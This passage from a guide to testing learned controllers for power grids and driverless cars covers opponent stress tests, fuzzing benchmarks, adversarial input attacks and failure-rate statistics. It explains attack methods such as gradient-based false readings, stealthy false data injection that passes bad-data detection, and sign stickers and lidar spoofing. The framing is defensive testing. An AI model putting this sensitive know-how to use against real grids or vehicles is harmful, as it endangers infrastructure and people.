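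| Controller | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu (robustness track winner) | 71 | 61 |
| Huawei (second) | 64 | 52 |
| State Grid of China (third) | 74 | 45 |
| A top entry from the earlier competition | 58 | 19 |
| Baseline that only reconnects lines | 26 | 11 |

The State Grid controller had the best score without an opponent, but fell behind the other two medallists once lines began to trip. The entry from the earlier competition lost two-thirds of its score. This suggests that facing an opponent during development helped the others, but Omnes and colleagues caution that they had only one strong controller from the earlier competition.

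They also checked whether the controllers kept the grid ready for the next line loss. At every step, they simulated losing each of the ten lines and checked whether this would cause overloads before the controller could respond. Their score puts 95% of the weight on the worst fifth of the lines (two of the ten). By that formula, a single line whose loss would cause an overload lowers the score by about 78%.

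Baidu's controller was clearly the best on this test. The Huawei and State Grid controllers did about as well as the baseline that only reconnects lines, despite their high competition scores. Omnes and colleagues believe that these two controllers relied on repairing the damage after an outage. Doing so may be enough to win a competition, but a control room following the N-1 rule has to make the grid secure before an outage happens.

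The opponent's limits depend on its purpose. According to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), the organisers of the next competition wanted an unpredictable opponent that treated all entrants alike. They again limited it to disconnecting one line at a time, because an overly aggressive opponent would make the competition an unrealistic game. By contrast, the opponent in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) can disconnect a critical line at every step, to imitate a worsening natural disaster. Neither setting will suit every claim, so someone testing a controller for release should choose the number and timing of outages to match the claim being tested.

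### Training with and without an opponent

Developers often train controllers against the same adversary they use in stress tests, and later results differ on how much this helps. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) used RL to train the adversary as well as the controller. In one illustrated run, a competition controller without this training let a line overload at the first step, and the grid lost stability at the sixth and soon blacked out. The version trained against an adversary spread the load better and kept the grid running, though a single run can't show how often the training helps.

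Van der Sar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on a 14-substation grid, with five training runs of each.

| Controller | Runs completed, no outages | Time survived, no outages | Time survived, with outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without an opponent | 78.6% | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| Trained with an opponent | 35.4% | 57.9% | 5.7% |
| Simulates every action and picks the best | 100% | 100% | 9.0% |
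| Does nothing | 0% | 20.9% | 1.9% |

Survival among controllers trained with an opponent was one percentage point higher under attack and 29 points lower on ordinary days than among those trained without one. The two groups also had different training settings, so the opponent may not explain the whole gap. No controller completed a run under attack, including the one that simulated every action. When every controller fails this early, the test is weak evidence of which is more robust, and the tester should ask whether any controller could have survived.

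The list of permitted actions mattered about as much as the opponent. When controllers trained against an opponent had nine actions chosen by experts instead of 133, their survival under attack rose from 5.7% to 6.9%, but the share of runs they completed on ordinary days fell from 35% to 9%.

*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) reports a more encouraging result on a grid with five substations. It measures how many training steps a controller needed before it could reliably complete a week of operation. For one design and one of the 20 test weeks, the average was 1.6 million steps without an opponent and 0.12 million with one. The 1.6 million average has a very wide spread, about what would result if one training run in five never learned to complete the week. Training with an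 opponent may therefore have kept an occasional run from failing to learn at all, as well as speeding up the others.

They measured that with no outages, so the result shows better learning rather than better resistance to line losses. The smaller grid and the different designs may also explain why the two studies disagree. Either way, the tester still has to measure the finished controller's performance with and without outages.

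### Six search methods on one driving controller

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran five fuzzers and random testing on the same controllers, with the same time limit. One controller was an RL-trained driving policy in the CARLA simulator. Each scenario was described by 66 numbers covering the route, the weather, the car's starting state and the positions of other vehicles. A run failed if the car collided or did not reach its destination within 200 steps, so some failures may be delays rather than crashes. The figures below are averages over five 12-hour searches.

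| Method | How it chooses tests | Tests | Failures | Failures per 100 tests | Kinds of failure behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Draws independently | 2,377 | 157 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | Alters scenarios that are sensitive to small changes | 1,909 | 291 | 15.2 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | Looks for failures that differ in behaviour | 2,175 | 195 | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | Generates unusual scenarios with a learned model | 2,380 | 188 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
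| CureFuzz | Favours scenarios that seem novel | 2,217 | 140 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | Cuts short runs that resemble earlier ones | 2,067 | 77 | 3.8 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures, at more than twice the rate of random testing. Its results varied widely across the five searches, with a standard deviation of 55% of the average. Two of the five fuzzers found fewer failures than random testing. On two simpler tasks, a car climbing a hill and a two-legged robot walking, only MDPFuzz beat random testing. Kang and colleagues point out that developers of new fuzzers often leave random testing out of their comparisons.

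The driving policy failed 7.2% of random scenarios before the search began, so its failures were easy to find. A controller close to release should fail far less often, and the ranking might then change. Random testing would be much less useful if it needed a million runs per failure, but a fuzzer that has to find a first failure to build on could also work poorly.

### Judging a failure

After a stress test finds a failure, the tester has to establish whether it could happen in practice, whether any controller could have avoided it, and whether it is new.

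A search for small margins exploits simulator errors, as training does, but it tends to find errors that make the controller look worse than it is. A second simulator or a test track can help expose these errors. The tester should also check each disturbance against physical limits and operating records. For example, a pedestrian can't reach 15 metres a second, and demand can't exceed the combined maximum load of everything connected to the grid.

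It helps to simplify the scenario before judging how likely it is. Suppose the grid collapses after a simulated storm trips six lines. The tester restores the lines one at a time, repeating the simulation after each change. If losing just two of the lines is enough to cause the collapse, the failure is probably much more likely than the original scenario, and its cause is easier to see.

Kang and colleagues check whether a failure was avoidable by running a second driving policy on the same scenario. They count the failure only if the second policy completes the scenario, which proves that the task was possible, at least in the simulator. If both policies fail, the scenario may be impossible, or the policies may share a weakness. Kang and colleagues discard these cases, which keeps impossible scenarios out of the count but can also hide real defects.

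The same uncertainty affects the grid competition. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* that every entry failed to complete the same nine of the robustness track's 24 test weeks, almost all of them in winter, when demand is high. Perhaps nobody could have kept the grid running in those weeks, or perhaps all the entrants missed a solution. One way to find out is to give an optimiser the full list of coming outages and let it search for a sequence of actions that works. If it proves that none exists, no controller limited to the same actions could have succeeded. Finding one would be less conclusive, because a real controller would not have known which outages were coming.

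Whether a collision counts as avoidable also depends on when the test scenario starts. The car that can't stop from 50 kilometres an hour for a pedestrian 10 metres ahead could stop from 30. With half a second to react and the same braking of 8 metres per second squared, it would need about 8.5 metres. If the pedestrian came from between parked cars outside a school, the controller's mistake was approaching too fast. A tester who starts the scenario when the pedestrian appears will wrongly judge the collision unavoidable.

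Finally, the tester has to decide whether a failure is new or a variant of a known one. In the benchmark, two failures count as different if either the starting scenario or the car's path differs, so almost any change produces another "unique" failure. Once a fuzzer finds a weakness, it can generate hundreds of variants by moving a car a few centimetres at a time, which inflates the count without revealing anything else about the controller.

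Kang and colleagues therefore also grouped the failures by how the vehicle moved. MDPFuzz's 291 failures fell into two groups, while G-Model's 188 fell into about ten. Two appears to be the fewest groups the method can produce, so MDPFuzz's failures may have been even more alike than that count suggests. However, similar movement doesn't guarantee a common cause. A more direct check is to fix the suspected cause and rerun all the variants. Those that now pass probably shared that cause, and the rest need another explanation.

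Failure counts can also be misleading after a repair. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on the failures that QDFuzz had found, and a new QDFuzz search then found 41.5% fewer. But on 1,000 separate random scenarios, its failure rate rose from 1.6% to 1.9%, which could be chance but gives no sign of a general improvement. After retraining on CureFuzz's failures, random testing found 48% more failures than before. Developers should therefore test a repaired controller with a different search method and rerun scenarios it used to pass.

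### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds no failures, the result applies only to that method, budget and set of disturbances. If a controller fails in one in 10,000 random scenarios, a random search of 2,000 runs has an 82% chance of finding no failures. Each method completed about that many runs on CARLA in 12 hours. Calculating the same chance for a directed search requires knowing how well the method suits the controller.

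The failures a test finds can depend on the search method. In the benchmark, different methods reached failures from starting scenarios that hardly overlapped, so each method missed failures that others found. A tester should run at least two methods that work differently, including random search, and repeat each with new random seeds.

Testers can use planted faults to check a search, just as they can to check a coverage measure. For example, they can make a copy of the controller brake late when a car cuts in from the left, then run the same search on it with the same budget. If the search misses the planted fault, finding no failures in the real controller is very weak evidence that it has none. If the search detects the planted fault, the evidence is stronger, but mainly for faults that are about as easy to trigger. A report of a search that found no failures should therefore give the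 method, the number of runs, the permitted disturbances, the smallest margin found, and which planted faults the search detected and missed.

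## Testing with corrupted and adversarial inputs

A stress test gives the controller accurate measurements of a difficult situation. Testers also need to leave the grid or road unchanged and give the controller wrong information about it. For example, a congestion controller might receive a reading of 85% of capacity for a line that is really at 104%, and take no action until protection equipment disconnects the line.

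In a simulator, the tester puts a small program between the simulated system and the controller. The simulator calculates the true state, the program alters the measurements, the controller chooses an action from the altered measurements, and the simulator applies that action to the true state. Measurements altered to make the controller act badly are called adversarial inputs.

### Setting the perturbation budget

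Any controller will fail if all its readings are wrong, so the test needs a perturbation budget, which limits how much, how often and where the program may alter the inputs. The tester first decides which signals the program may alter. Tjhay and colleagues alter readings of generation, demand and line flow, but leave the controller's software and outgoing commands alone, arguing that utilities protect these better. The tester then chooses among several ways to limit the size of the changes.

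| What the budget limits | Example | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| The change in any one reading | Every flow reading may be up to 5% off | Poor calibration, or slight tampering with everything |
| The number of altered readings | Any two readings may take any value | Dead meters, or an intruder in one substation |
| The combined size of all the changes | The square root of the sum of squared changes stays below a limit | A disturbance that may be spread out or concentrated |

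Tests also need to limit when an attacker can alter readings, because an attacker who can alter one reading in one step out of 20, but can choose the step, may do more harm than constant small errors.

A controller that tolerates random noise may fail under deliberate errors of the same size, because an attacker can choose errors that all push its decision the same way. Suppose a controller's score for an action depends equally on 100 readings, and each reading is wrong by one unit. If the errors are random, most of them cancel out, and their sum is typically about 10 units. If an attacker chooses them all to push the score in one direction, the sum is 100. This gap widens as the number of inputs grows, and a camera image has millions.

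Random noise is still a useful test of how a controller handles ordinary meter error. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) simulated a controller that turns down solar panels, car chargers and heat pumps. They used the layout of a real German grid, with measurements from only 10% of its connection points. The controller reduced the total size of limit violations by 98.9% with accurate readings and by 98.8% with noise based on the manufacturers' stated accuracy.

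Errors in the model of the grid did much more damage than errors in the meter readings. Hoppe and colleagues also trained a controller on a model in which the electrical properties of the lines were wrong, typically by about 5%. On the correct grid, that controller reduced violations by only 79.6%. The part of the software that detects violations missed 9.2% of them, compared with 0.3% before. Testing with meter errors alone would not have revealed this weakness. None of these errors was chosen to cause harm, so the results don't show how the controller would perform under attack.

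### How much the attacker knows

In a white-box test, the attacking program has access to the controller's internal workings, including its neural network weights. It can calculate the gradient, which shows how the controller's score for an action changes as each reading rises or falls. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once, moving every reading in the harmful direction by the maximum amount the test allows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and moves any reading that has passed the limit back to it.

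A hypothetical controller switches a line when 0.6 × A + 0.4 × B is above 95, where A and B are the percentage loadings of two lines. The true loadings are 98% and 94%, which give a total of 96.4, so the controller should act. Because the total rises with either reading, an attacker who wants to prevent the switch lowers both. Reducing each reading by 2% lowers the total to about 94.5, and the controller does nothing.

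In a black-box test, the attacking program can't inspect the controller, but it may be able to send it inputs and observe the answers. It can then estimate the gradient by moving one reading at a time up and down by a small amount h:

gradient for one reading ≈ (score with the reading raised by h − score with it lowered by h) ÷ 2h

This takes two queries per reading, or 200 queries for 100 readings. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) reports that finding an attack took less than half a second per step, which is fast enough to attack a congestion controller that acts every five minutes.

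An attacker who can't query the controller can build a substitute, develop an attack on it, and hope the attack also works on the real controller. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* tested whether attacks transfer between competition controllers, although its adversary disconnected lines rather than falsifying readings. An adversary trained against one winning controller cut another entrant's survival from 451 steps to 98. An adversary trained against a weak baseline was much less effective against the winner, which still survived 444 steps instead of its usual 790. Testers who use substitutes should therefore choose strong ones, and developers can't rely on keeping their code secret to prevent attacks.

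A white-box test normally gives the attacker the greatest advantage, so passing one is better evidence than passing a transfer test with the same budget. But the result also depends on how well the attacking program searches. In *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning*, Prasad, Hassanaly and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker to tamper with the settings of conventional frequency controllers in a simulated grid. They first tried all 30 attacks that make the same change throughout a five-second run. The most damaging scored 584. Three training runs of the learned attacker scored 584, 590 and 1,085.

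A tester who stopped after the first training run would have found nothing worse than the simple search had. The highest score was also suspect, because sudden jumps in frequency suggested that the attacker was exploiting numerical errors in the simulator. Prasad and colleagues add that the attacker's actions would have been easy to detect in practice. Testers should therefore repeat the search and check its highest-scoring result in another simulator, as they would in a stress test.

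### Whether existing checks would catch the change

Grid operators already check their data with a program called a state estimator. It finds the voltages that best fit all the measurements, then calculates what each meter should read. Bad-data detection flags readings that are too far from the calculated values.

Suppose 100 MW enters a substation on one line and leaves on two others, with 50 MW on each. If someone changes one outgoing reading to 55 MW, the substation appears to send out 5 MW more than it receives. If they also change the other to 45 MW, the totals match again. They would also have to alter readings elsewhere to make the whole set consistent.

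The mathematics shows which changes can pass. In a simplified model, the measurements are z = Hx plus small errors, where x is the state of the grid and H describes how each measurement depends on it. The detector examines the residual, z − Hx̂, where x̂ is the best-fitting state. If an attacker adds Hc to the measurements, for any change of state c, the best-fitting state becomes x̂ + c. The new residual is

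z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. The detector misses the change because the false readings describe a grid that could exist. An attacker needs to know a lot about the network to calculate such a change, and needs access to enough meters to make it.

A percentage limit is a poor substitute for a detector. Tjhay and colleagues cap some of their changes to readings at 10% because an earlier study stated that state estimation can't detect changes up to that size. Chen and colleagues assume that changes of around 5% would go unnoticed. Neither experiment includes a detector. Their programs alter readings without keeping them consistent with one another, so a real detector might catch many of these changes while missing larger ones that keep the readings consistent.

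A simulation is better if it passes the altered readings through the control room's actual checks before they reach the controller. Testers can then report how many altered readings the checks caught and how much harm the rest did. They also need to examine what happens after a check rejects a reading, because the controller may fail in a different way if it receives a blank or an old value instead.

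### Three kinds of false readings on one grid controller

Tjhay and colleagues provide the most complete published example of such a test on a congestion controller. They took a trained controller for a 14-bus grid in Grid2Op and ran 35 episodes of up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks. They compared its performance with accurate readings and with three programs that altered its readings:

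- The random program imitates faulty instruments. At each step it has a set chance, from 20% to 100%, of corrupting one more value. One time in five it replaces the value with zero, and otherwise it multiplies it by a random factor. Each fault lasts six steps on average.
- The gradient program alters the readings at every step to lower the controller's score for its best action. It estimates gradients by querying the controller and changes each reading by at most 10%.
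- The learned program uses RL to choose when and how to attack. It can do nothing, replace up to three values with zero or a very large number, or make gradient-based changes of up to 10% that push the controller towards a particular action.

Four main measures show how false readings affect a controller. Reward loss is the total reward with accurate readings minus the total with false ones. Changed actions are the steps at which false readings make the controller choose a different action. Survival time is the number of steps before the grid fails. A similarity score shows how much a changed action has in common with the original, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (identical).

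| Program | Reward and survival, compared with accurate readings | Changed actions per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% chance per step | Above 90% | 6.1 | 0.005 |
| Random, 100% chance per step | Not all above 90% | 33.7 | 0.004 |
| Gradient | Above 90% | 1.7 | 0.240 |
| Learned | Below 30% | 53.4 | 0.025 |

The learned program did far more damage, but of the three programs, only the gradient program had to keep every change within 10%. The learned program could blank values or make them enormous, which a basic range check might catch. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from choosing the right moment and how much from larger changes.

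In the random tests at the 100% setting, about six faults are active at a time, and roughly one of them is a blanked value. The controller performed much better under these faults than under the learned program, so blanking values at random moments can't explain the collapse. The collapse must depend on which values are blanked and when, or on the very large numbers. Rerunning the learned program with only its 10% changes would help separate these explanations.

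Reward and survival time also overlap as measures, because a run that ends early stops collecting reward. Counting changed actions is hard, because one different action changes the grid and everything the controller observes afterwards. To measure the direct effect of false readings, a tester can give the controller both the true and the false version at every step and compare the actions it chooses.

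Some false readings cause unnecessary work rather than a blackout. Tjhay and colleagues therefore divide the total reward by the number of steps on which the controller acted. Random faults reduced this ratio considerably, so the controller was switching more equipment for each unit of reward. Under the gradient program, the ratio rose above 120% of its normal value.

Recovery was slowest under the learned program. The grid's state took an average of 1,057 steps, or about 88 hours, to go from its furthest point from the undisturbed course to its best recovery, compared with 452 steps under the gradient program and about 290 to 340 under the random one. The best recovery can still fall short of the undisturbed course, so a tester should also set a level that counts as recovered.

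Tjhay and colleagues also counted how often the controller's action changed when each reading was substantially wrong. Under the gradient program, the sensitive readings included line flows and the demand at one substation. An operator could use such a list to decide which meters to duplicate or protect first.

The researchers set no pass threshold and leave setting one to future work with the people responsible for the grid. Keeping more than 90% of normal performance isn't enough to show a pass, because a claim about the controller would limit the number of failed days, and an average survival time doesn't give that number.

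### Earlier results with equal budgets

Chen and colleagues had already separated the effect of an error's direction from that of its size by comparing chosen false readings with random noise of the same overall size. They fed both kinds of input to two RL controllers and to a conventional controller that plans with a simplified model of the grid. The table shows average rewards over 200 test samples for voltage control on a 39-bus grid. Values closer to zero are better.

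| Controller | Accurate readings | Random noise | Chosen false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| RL, trained with PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| RL, trained with A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

The chosen readings hurt both RL controllers far more than noise did. They also hurt the model-based controller, but much less. The results varied widely between samples, which may be why the PPO controller appears to do better with noise than with accurate readings. On a smaller, six-bus grid, false readings led an RL controller to charge a battery when demand was already high, overloading a line for more than eight hours in a day.

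Chen and colleagues report that, in congestion control, deliberately chosen false readings reduced a controller's reward by over 75%, compared with about 17% for random noise. However, the controller performed poorly even with accurate readings, surviving an average of only 18 steps, so this result is weak evidence about stronger controllers.

### Training against false readings

Adversarial training can expose a controller to false readings or to an opponent that trips power lines. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that too large an attack budget can make the task impossible to learn, while too small a budget gives little protection.

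The kind of attacker used in training also matters, because training against an easy attack may give no protection against a harder one. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* retrained a competition-winning controller against several adversaries that disconnected lines. Training against the learned adversary raised the controller's survival under that adversary from 46 steps to 333. It also raised survival under random disconnections, which were not part of that training, from 65 steps to 308. With no attack, average survival rose from 738 steps to the full 864. But controllers trained against random disconnections lasted an average of 24 steps against the learned adversary, no better than the original controller.

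Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, apply the idea to false readings. Their controller sets inverters, transformer taps, capacitors and batteries once an hour on a simulated 123-bus distribution grid. It reads each voltage as a multiple of its nominal value. The attack can change each reading by up to 0.1, which is the full width of the permitted voltage range, 0.95 to 1.05.

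Three controllers were trained, one normally, one against FGSM (the single-step attack) and one against PGD (the repeated-step attack). Each was then tested for 50 simulated days by counting how often a voltage left the permitted range.

| Training | Reward, accurate readings | Violations under FGSM | Violations under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −7.11 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Against FGSM | −6.88 | 0 | 257 |
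| Against PGD | −6.73 | 0 | 0 |

The normally trained controller had 650 violations even with accurate readings. The FGSM attack reduced its reward more than PGD did, but PGD caused more violations. A tester who compared only rewards would have wrongly concluded that FGSM was more dangerous for voltage.

Training against PGD removed all the violations in these tests and slightly improved the reward in normal operation. Chung and Zhang suggest that adversarial training helps the controller explore more situations. The normally trained controller may also have been a weak baseline, given its 650 violations.

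It is still partly unknown how much retraining worsens normal operation. The reward includes a penalty for operating equipment, but the results don't include separate counts of switching or violations for the retrained controllers when readings are accurate. The PGD-trained controller made 8.7 switches an hour under FGSM attack and 6.2 under PGD attack, but operators would also want the rate for normal operation.

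Testing the PGD-trained controller with FGSM did not expose it to a truly new attack. FGSM is close to a single step of PGD, so the controller had already been trained against something stronger. The FGSM-trained controller's results are more informative, because it had no violations under FGSM but 257 under PGD. The PGD-trained controller could fail in the same way under an attack that resembles neither method.

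A proper retest would pit the finished controller against a program that learns when to attack over the whole day. It would also try larger budgets and alter other readings, such as battery charge. It would include an attack that doesn't use gradients, because training can make a controller's gradients misleading without removing its weaknesses. Even if every attack fails, only a mathematical proof can rule out a harmful change within a small budget.

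### Altered signs, patches and false sensor returns

An attacker can mislead a vehicle without breaking into its computers by changing what its sensors pick up. For example, stickers on a stop sign can make perception software miss it, and a printed poster can make the software detect a sign that isn't there. When testing sticker attacks, researchers limit the sticker's area and position rather than the change in each pixel. A printed pattern has to work from many distances and angles and in different light, so an attack that works on a digital image may fail when printed.

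Attackers can also target road markings. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier research in which patches on the road surface made lane-centring systems steer out of their lane within a driver's reaction time, so a human supervisor would have had little chance to correct the steering.

Lidar and radar can receive false returns. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that compromising even one sensor can mislead the vehicle's decisions. In a simulator, the tester can add lidar points in the shape of a car 15 metres ahead, or delete the points that come from a pedestrian. The tester should limit the number of altered points, their direction and how long the attack lasts, based on what real equipment could produce. A phantom car can make the vehicle brake hard, so the test should include another vehicle following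 behind.

A vehicle can compare readings from its sensors, much as a control room compares readings from its meters. If the lidar detects a car but the camera and radar detect nothing, the software may ignore the lidar reading. But the same rule could make it ignore a real pedestrian on a dark road whom only the lidar detects. Testers therefore need to include both false and real objects that only one sensor detects, because reducing one type of error may increase the other.

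### From a misread image to a driving error

Researchers measure most published attacks by the share of images that a recognition model misreads. However, vehicles act on a sequence of images, and their other software can correct or magnify the model's mistakes.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that its printed signs consistently misled a commercial sign recognition system in real driving conditions. A broader study presented at the 2025 NDSS security conference, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), found much less success. It tested four recent car models from popular brands with stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

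Researchers recreated three published attack methods, designed each sticker on two publicly available models, and tested the stickers on four cars, using every type of sign each car could recognise. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never worked, giving an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average in the original papers was 51.6% when attacks designed on one model were tested on another. One method had succeeded on an unnamed commercial vehicle in its original paper but failed on all four cars.

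Wang and colleagues found a possible explanation in how the cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work throughout the approach, while a fake sign has to work only once. If the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to detect and remember a sign, the researchers estimate

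success in hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

success in faking a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

where each f is the share of images misread in that stretch. With five stretches and half the images misread in each, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%. An image-by-image score would be 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to attacks on publicly available models. One attack hid the sign in 56.8% of images, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was only 6.6%. Attacks made with another method, designed on one model and tried on others, had estimated success rates of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one. They didn't try fake signs on the four cars, so the low success rate there covers only hiding attacks, which are harder.

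Memory can't be the whole explanation, because both successful stickers worked on a car that remembers signs, and no sticker worked on the one car that showed no such memory. The formulas also treat the stretches as independent. If a sticker that works at 30 metres usually works at 20 metres too, the formula for hiding underestimates the danger.

The researchers also ran the tests at 5 miles an hour, the speed limit in the car park they used. A car covers 30 metres in about 13 seconds at that speed, but in under three seconds at 25 miles an hour. If the car needs one second to register a sign and misreads 90% of the images in each second, the estimated chance of hiding the sign is 24% at the lower speed and 75% at the higher one. The low success rate may therefore not hold at normal driving speeds. Three failed runs are also weak evidence about any one combination, since a sticker that works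 half the time would fail three times in a row one time in eight.

Even this study counts an attack as successful if the car fails to display the sign when it should, whether or not the car or its driver would have reacted to the sign, so it doesn't measure the effect on driving. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tests four object detectors in a full driving system with tracking, planning and control. It measures outcomes such as collisions under three attacks, and identifies limitations that keep the attacks from strongly affecting the whole system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* likewise notes that an attack can hide objects more than 70% of the time without affecting the driving.

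A detector's miss rate alone doesn't determine whether a car will brake in time, partly because the car's software tracks objects across images. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 70% of images, and the tracking software forgets a pedestrian only after ten missed images in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance that any particular ten images are all misses is about 3%, so the car usually keeps track of the pedestrian. But if an adversarial patch works only at close range, the misses may all occur in a row just before the car needs to brake. The miss rate is 70% in both cases, so testers also need to record when the misses occur.

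Closed-loop tests capture this difference. *AD$^2$* (2026) tests driving software that uses one neural network for most of the task. It attacks only the cameras, which shows how much the driving depends on the images. A claim about an attacker who can affect several sensors needs a separate test.

*ReasonBreak* (2026) examines models that take in images, produce written reasoning and then choose a path. In its closed-loop tests, successful attacks affected safety differently depending on the model and the type of incident, and the error in the planned path alone did not capture these effects. Some types of incident became less common under attack. The paper warns against treating this as an improvement, because a car that is already driving badly may avoid one failure by moving into another. For example, an attack might make a car hit another vehicle before it would have run off the road.

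Testers should run every scenario with and without the attack, using the same starting conditions and random numbers, and record all types of incident. If the car also fails without the attack, that pair of runs is weak evidence about the attack, but it shows that the driving software needs work.

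## Estimating how often the controller will fail

Stress tests and attacks show how a controller can fail, but they use unusually bad conditions, so the share of runs that fail is a poor guide to how often the controller will fail in ordinary operation. To estimate that rate, the tester needs to sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur, or correct for the difference. The estimate excludes deliberate attacks because they have no stable rate.

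### What a clean record shows

Suppose a controller fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

A controller that fails more often than 3 times in n runs on average has less than a 5% chance of completing n independent runs without a failure. The grid claim set out earlier allows fewer than one failed day in 1,000, so testing it requires about 3,000 simulated days without a failure. The pedestrian claim allows fewer than one failed run in 10,000, which requires about 30,000 runs without a failure. It also limits needless hard braking to once in 2 million kilometres, which requires 6 million kilometres without a single case.

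Each failure during testing increases the number of trials needed. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one failure, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three. The tester has to fix the number of trials beforehand, because extending the test after a failure gives the controller a second chance to pass. Suppose the plan is 3,000 days, the controller fails on one of them, and the tester carries on to 4,744 days because that is enough for a record with one failure. A controller with a true failure rate of one day in 1,000 would then have about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

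A plan that tolerates no failures will also often reject good controllers. A controller that fails on one day in 3,000 fails a third as often as the claim allows, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 days without a failure. A longer test that permits a few failures would pass it more often.

### Why road testing alone can't settle deaths

The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

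That case requires the least driving, because it assumes a perfect record. The report also estimates how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how far it must drive to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers.

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
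| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At the human rate, a fleet would cause about 96 deaths in 8.8 billion miles. Random variation in a count is about its square root, so a 95% interval of plus or minus 20% requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. The figure in the last row is the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% safer. A 50% chance would require only 5 billion miles.

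The limit was known before anyone applied it to cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the RAND report does not cite the aerospace work of Butler and Finelli or of Littlewood and Strigini, which came almost a quarter of a century earlier.

The estimate also depends on whether deaths, crashes or vehicles are counted. Driverless Future, a website, argues that the report should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people for reasons unrelated to the driver. Its figures show about 9% more deaths than fatal crashes, so the correction would raise 275 million miles to roughly 300 million. Counting vehicles instead of crashes is a larger adjustment in the other direction. A fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the human figure should count vehicles as well, and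 Waymo cites national data in which 5.9 million crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles.

### What the driverless record settles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five US metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same places. The crash counts below are calculated from the differences it published.

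| Outcome | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | about 437 | about 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | about 58 | about 3 |

Chance can't explain the difference for the first two outcomes. There were only three serious crashes, but 58 were expected. If the human figure is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction in serious crashes runs from about 85% to 99%.

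Waymo's figures for individual cities need more care. It lists 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance in Los Angeles, so zero is strong evidence that its cars are safer there. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have had none about 15% of the time.

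*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, reached a similar result on less data. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The researchers had to judge which incidents a reasonable person would have reported. They counted only 22% of 736 public-road crashes across all companies, and a looser standard would have made the driverless cars look worse.

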